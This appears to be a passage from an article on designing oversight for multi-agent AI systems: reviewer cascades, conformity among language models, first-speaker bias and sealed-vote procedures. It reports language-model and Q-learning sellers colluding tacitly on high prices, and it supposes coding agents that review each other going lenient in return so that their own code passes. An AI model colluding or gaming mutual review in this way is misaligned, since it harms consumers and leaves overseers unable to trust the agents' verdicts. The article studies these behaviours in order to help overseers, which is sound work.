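| 11 reviewers, answer right if all agree | 99.99% | 75% |

The two unanimous tallies look identical, so an overseer needs to know what each reviewer had seen in order to tell them apart.

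The figure for reviewers who decide in sequence assumes that a reviewer with balanced evidence flips a coin. If that reviewer follows its own test instead, its verdict gives the next reviewer more information. *Algorithmic Approaches to Sequential Decision-Making and Social Epistemology* (2026) treats this version as a random walk in which a cascade begins once one answer is two votes ahead. When each test is right 70% of the time, the paper's formula gives the sequence an 84% chance of reaching the right answer, slightly better than five sealed verdicts.

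The figure for sealed verdicts assumes that the reviewers make independent mistakes. This is doubtful for copies of one model, which may share mistakes even when sealing prevents them from copying each other. If all 11 copies gave the same verdict on half of the programs and erred independently on the rest, the majority would be right only 81% of the time.

The reviewers in the sequence also see verdicts without reasons. If each shared its test result, the eleventh could count all 11 results and be right 92% of the time, the same as in the sealed vote. Language-model agents usually give reasons, so we can't tell from the theory alone whether they will herd.

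### Herding among language models

In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) used 13 language models to repeat a well-known experiment on human taste. Agents saw the titles of 48 newly generated songs, chose four, read the lyrics and decided which to recommend. For each model, the agents in one "world" worked without seeing anyone else's choices. In 16 other worlds, each agent saw how many recommendations every song had received so far, and eight of those worlds also listed the most popular songs first.

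The visible counts changed the results for all 13 models. The agents' recommendations moved away from their independent choices about nine times as far as people's did in the original experiment, by a standard measure of the difference between two distributions, and about four times as far when the list was also sorted by popularity. With the sorted list, the first 30 agents' choices predicted a song's later popularity better than its appeal when agents chose independently, and this was true for every model.

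In 15 of 16 worlds, people's choices also drifted back towards the better songs as the experiment went on. The models showed no consistent drift. Hashemi and colleagues warn that the comparison with humans is loose, because people heard and downloaded songs while the agents read lyrics. The comparison between agents with and without counts avoids this problem, but it concerns taste, where no answer is wrong.

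More capable models herded less in this experiment, but *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026) reports the opposite for chains of agents that approve or deny applications. Agents in chains of small models agreed about 90% of the time and corrected about 20% of errors, while those in chains of models with at least 70 billion parameters agreed more than 99.9% of the time and corrected almost no errors.

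What the agents shared may explain the conflict. Hashemi and colleagues' agents saw only numbers, whereas the agents in the chains read each other's written reasons, and a capable model's reasons sound more authoritative. If this explanation is right, sharing reasons can make a cascade worse, although it prevents one in the theoretical model. The next reviewer can count a test result as separate evidence, but a fluent paragraph may contain no evidence beyond the verdict. It can also distort the evidence. When one agent called a risk "slightly elevated but acceptable", later agents denied 23% more applications than when they read the same data in neutral words.

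*Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (2026) reports that, in earlier studies, a model changed its answer more often when the opposing majority was larger, its own confidence was lower, or the other agent was labeled an expert. The paper itself compares the effect of the same answer with and without a named speaker, and concludes that most conformity does not depend on having one. Deleting the agents' names from a transcript is therefore unlikely to restore independence, and an overseer would have to hide the answers themselves.

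A builder can measure this tendency before running the agents together. *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* (2026) studied how posts spread through networks of agents. Measurements of one agent were enough to predict the spread, but only if they recorded how the agent responded to the number of its contacts who had already shared the post. Similarly, someone testing a reviewer for use in a sequence should test it with no earlier approvals in view, then with one, then with two, because its accuracy when reviewing alone is weak evidence of its accuracy when reviewing third.

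### The first speaker in a panel

Agents in a group chat can answer each other over several rounds, which gives them more chances to correct a bad start. *When Order Matters* (Xu, Hooi and Qiao, 2026) tested how much the start still matters. Each panel had two copies of a weaker model and one stronger model. The models spoke in a fixed order for four rounds, each reading all the earlier messages, and the panel's answer was the majority of their final answers. Unlike the debaters in the previous section, they had no assigned sides and no judge.

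Xu and colleagues formed ten panels from seven models and gave each panel 798 multiple-choice questions from four benchmarks, which covered graduate-level science, algebra and other subjects. Each panel answered the questions twice, once with the strong model first and once with it last. The researchers measured influence using only the questions on which the weak and strong models gave different answers when working alone and the panel's final answer was one of those two. Influence is the percentage of these questions on which the panel gave the strong model's answer.

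| | Strong model's influence | Panel's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Strong model first | 79.8% | 68.8% |
| Strong model last | 58.8% | 66.4% |

Moving the strong model from last to first raised its influence by 21 percentage points and the panel's accuracy by 2.3 points. Accuracy rose on all four benchmarks.

Xu and colleagues call this a first-speaker bias, but part of it may be a response to how many earlier answers agree. A strong model that speaks last has read two answers from copies of the same weak model, which usually match each other, while one that speaks first has read none. Putting the strong model in the middle would help separate the effect of speaking order from the effect of agreement.

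The results also support letting agents see each other's answers. In either order, the panel was right more often than the strong model alone (62.3%) or the weak model alone (41.3%). A sealed vote would probably have done worse, because the two weak copies would usually have outvoted the strong model, leaving accuracy close to the weak model's 41%. The case for sealed votes depends on voters having similar ability and making different mistakes.

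Xu and colleagues then changed the strong model's instructions to protect its influence when it spoke last. Telling it to be less agreeable raised its influence by 9.6 points and accuracy by 1.6 points, while telling it to be more agreeable lowered accuracy by 5.1 points. Also telling the weak models to be more agreeable gave the less agreeable strong model even more influence, but accuracy was lower than when only the strong model's instructions changed. The weak models evidently sometimes had something to contribute that would have been lost if the panel had deferred to its strongest member.

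### Voting and discussion

When a panel of agents discusses a question and then votes, either step may explain its success. In *Debate or Vote* (2025), Choi, Zhu and Li separated the two across seven benchmarks and found that a majority vote of the agents' first answers accounted for most of the improvement that earlier researchers had credited to discussion. In their mathematical model, discussion moves individual agents towards and away from the right answer but leaves their average chance of being right unchanged. On this account, discussion helps only if something makes agents more likely to accept a correction than a mistake.

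This may not happen by itself, because Qu, Fu and Hu (2026) found models easier to mislead than to correct. Instructing models to resist pressure is not a complete remedy. Hussain and Nielbo (2026) report that measures against conformity make models ignore more good advice as well as more bad advice. Xu and colleagues' result with the less agreeable strong model only partly fits this pattern, because there the overseer knew which agent should be less agreeable.

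### Prices set in turn and prices set at once

Seeing each other's moves can also help agents cooperate in ways the overseer doesn't want. Economists have studied this most closely in pricing software. Sellers collude tacitly when they keep prices above the competitive level without agreeing to, because each expects the others to punish a price cut.

The threat of retaliation works only if the other sellers notice a price cut soon enough. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) uses a simulated market in which four sellers earn about 0.20 each per round at the monopoly price and 0.08 each under competition. A seller that undercuts the other three earns 0.34 per round until they respond. If they respond after one round, two rounds of competition cancel its gain. If they take ten rounds to notice, it takes twelve rounds of competition to do the same.

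In *Autonomous Algorithmic Collusion*, Klein (2020) simulated two sellers that took turns setting prices. Each used Q-learning, a simple method that estimates by trial and error how much profit each action brings in the long run. Each seller chose among seven prices based only on its rival's current price. In 667 of 1,000 runs, the sellers settled on prices above the competitive level, and neither could earn more by departing from them. In 241 of those runs, they reached the price that maximised their joint profit. When Klein forced one seller in those 241 runs to cut its price, the rival responded with cuts that cost the first seller more than it had gained, and both prices were high again within a few rounds.

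Simultaneous moves don't prevent this. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020), two Q-learning programs set prices at the same time, each knowing both prices from the previous round. The programs captured 70% to 90% of the extra profit available from full collusion, and they too learned to punish price cuts. When Calvano and colleagues removed the memory of past prices, only a modest extra profit remained. The two studies used different markets, so their figures don't show which kind of timing leads to more collusion.

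*Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (Conjeaud, Abel and Kalogeratos, 2026) comes closest to a direct comparison. The study varied how often two programs changed their prices at the same time, from always to never, and how much information each program had about its rival. When the programs never changed prices at the same time, they moved one at a time, with the mover chosen at random.

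| What each program knows | Always move together | Never move together |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the rival | Collusion, if they seldom experiment | Close to competitive |
| Rival's average price since its own last move | Strong collusion | Hardly any |
| Rival's current price | Strong collusion | Strong collusion |

Moving one at a time prevented most collusion unless each program could see exactly what the other was charging. When programs move simultaneously, they can both end up charging high prices even if they know nothing about each other, because both learn at the same time that low prices earn little and both switch. If only one can switch at a time, the other undercuts it and it lowers its price again.

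Klein suggested that authorities could prevent collusion by making sellers update prices at the same moment, as long as the programs couldn't condition on past prices. Conjeaud and colleagues' first row shows that this can fail even when that condition is met. They also point to petrol stations in Western Australia, which have had to set prices simultaneously once a day since 2001. Most academic studies associate the rule with higher prices and tacit collusion. Germany published petrol prices without requiring simultaneous changes, and competition increased. The two markets differ in other ways, so the comparison is only supporting evidence.

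Researchers dispute whether Q-learning is a realistic danger. In Calvano and colleagues' simulations, a typical pair of programs took 850,000 rounds to settle, and *Artificial Collusion* argues that such programs learn to collude too slowly to matter to a firm. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) found that newer algorithms with neural networks sometimes learn to collude faster. Language models need far less practice. Lee cites a 2024 experiment by Fish and colleagues in which GPT-4 agents, instructed only to maximise long-run profit, reached high prices within a few dozen rounds.

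### Language models as sellers

Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, tested how seeing past prices affects such agents. They scored prices from 0 for the competitive level to 1 for the level that maximises joint profit. Two agents that saw the full history of both sellers' prices ended up near 1. Hiding the rival's price roughly halved the score, and so did replacing the round-by-round history with a summary. Combining both changes with less frequent decisions and a different way of stating prices lowered it to 0.13. Each version was run only five times and results varied widely between runs, so the direction of these effects is more reliable than their size.

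With full histories and visible prices, the agents also mentioned the rival's behaviour in at least 96% of their notes, for example when they wrote about wanting to avoid a price war. With summaries and hidden prices, they did so in at most 6%.

Hiding prices didn't always restore competition. In one run, an agent that couldn't see its rival's price noticed from its own sales that it could still find buyers at high prices, and followed its rival in raising them. The average price was 0.26, lower than the 0.36 when both agents could see each other's prices, but still well above the competitive level.

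In Lee's experiment, four sellers set prices at the same time after seeing everyone's prices from earlier rounds. Four Claude agents captured 79% of the extra profit from collusion, and four Gemini agents captured 72%. In mixed markets, Gemini opened with the highest price and the others settled a few cents below it, so Gemini became the leader without any turn order. It earned less than the Claude and DeepSeek agents that followed it. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) also paired unlike sellers, such as a patient one with a short-sighted one. Prices fell but stayed above the competitive level.

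None of these experiments made language-model sellers alternate, so the effect of turn-taking on them is unknown. The experiments do show that a simultaneous round offers little protection if the agents see the results afterwards and play again.

The same reasoning probably applies to agents that check each other's work. Suppose two coding agents review each other's code every day, and each scores better when its own code passes. If each sees the other's verdict on its code, it can be as lenient or strict in return. Conjeaud and colleagues advise platforms to give pricing programs averages over time instead of rivals' current prices. An overseer could likewise let each agent see the other's code, which it needs to find faults, but withhold individual verdicts or assign reviewers at random.

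### Correcting earlier agents

But a later agent can correct an earlier one only if it sees what the earlier one did. In Barrak's pipeline, described above, later agents repaired about six wrong answers for every right answer they spoiled. An agent that changes its answer after reading another's may also have found a better argument rather than conformed, a distinction central to *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026).

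Cascades are fragile in theory too. In the example with 70% tests, two matching verdicts make an answer about three times as likely as its opposite, however many reviewers have repeated it since. A later reviewer whose test is right more than 75.3% of the time should therefore trust its own result over all the earlier verdicts. Its verdict then gives the reviewers after it new evidence, if they know its test is better, so one good reviewer near the end can correct a long run of wrong verdicts. But this reviewer has to trust its own test, and the strong models in Xu and colleagues' panels often gave way to weaker ones.

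Agents also have to see earlier work when one task builds on another, as when a coding agent implements another agent's plan. The argument for independence applies to judgements about the same question. A team can keep a fixed turn order for the work and still hide each agent's verdict on it from the others until all the verdicts are in.

### Independent answers first, discussion afterwards

An overseer can have most of both benefits by collecting answers before the agents talk:

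1. Each agent answers alone and gives its reasons. The system stores the answer where no other agent can read it.
2. The overseer counts the answers. This is the tally to use as evidence.
3. If the agents disagree, the system reveals the answers and reasons, and the agents discuss them.
4. Each agent gives a final answer, and the log keeps both sets.

The overseer can use the first count to decide which cases are worth discussing. If three independent reviewers are each right 70% of the time, all three agree in 37% of cases, and they are right in 93% of those. In the other 63%, they split two to one, and the majority is right only 70% of the time, no better than a single reviewer. The overseer can accept the unanimous answers, or check a sample of them, and reserve discussion for the split cases.

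Keeping the agents' answers from before and after the discussion also shows how the discussion changed them. If agents move towards the right answer about as often as away from it, the overseer can drop the discussion and save the tokens. If a split regularly turns into agreement with whoever spoke first, the final agreement adds no information to the count of first answers. The agents can write their first answers in parallel, so this step takes little extra time, though every agent has to study the question in full.

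The procedure doesn't help with errors that all the agents share. For those, an overseer needs different models, different instructions or different tests. The procedure also gives every agent one vote, which is a mistake if the overseer knows that one agent is much better than the others.

### When a second reviewer should see the first review

Whether a second reviewer should see the first review depends on what the second review is for. If the overseer wants to know how likely the code is to be sound, the second reviewer should work without seeing the first review, so that its approval counts as separate evidence. A reviewer asked to check the first review, for example whether a reported fault is real, has to read it.

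It is less clear whether seeing the first review helps a second reviewer whose task is to find more faults. The second reviewer may avoid repeating work, or it may assume that little is left to find. Suppose each reviewer, working alone, finds 60% of the faults, and their misses are independent. Together they find 84%. If reading an approval makes the second reviewer careless, so that it finds only 30% of what the first one missed, the total falls to 72%. If the first review leads it to untested parts and it finds 80% of what remains, the total rises to 92%. A builder can find out which happens by planting faults that the first review misses and running the second reviewer with and without that review.

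Without such a test, the safer default is to hide the first review until the second reviewer has submitted its own. The second reviewer can then read the first review and add to its own verdict. Hiding the first review matters most when the first reviewer is the weaker of the two, when the overseer doesn't fully trust it, or when a wrong approval can't be undone. If there is time for only one pass, the second reviewer can see the first reviewer's tests and results but not its conclusion, and then rerun a doubtful test or choose one that the first reviewer left out.
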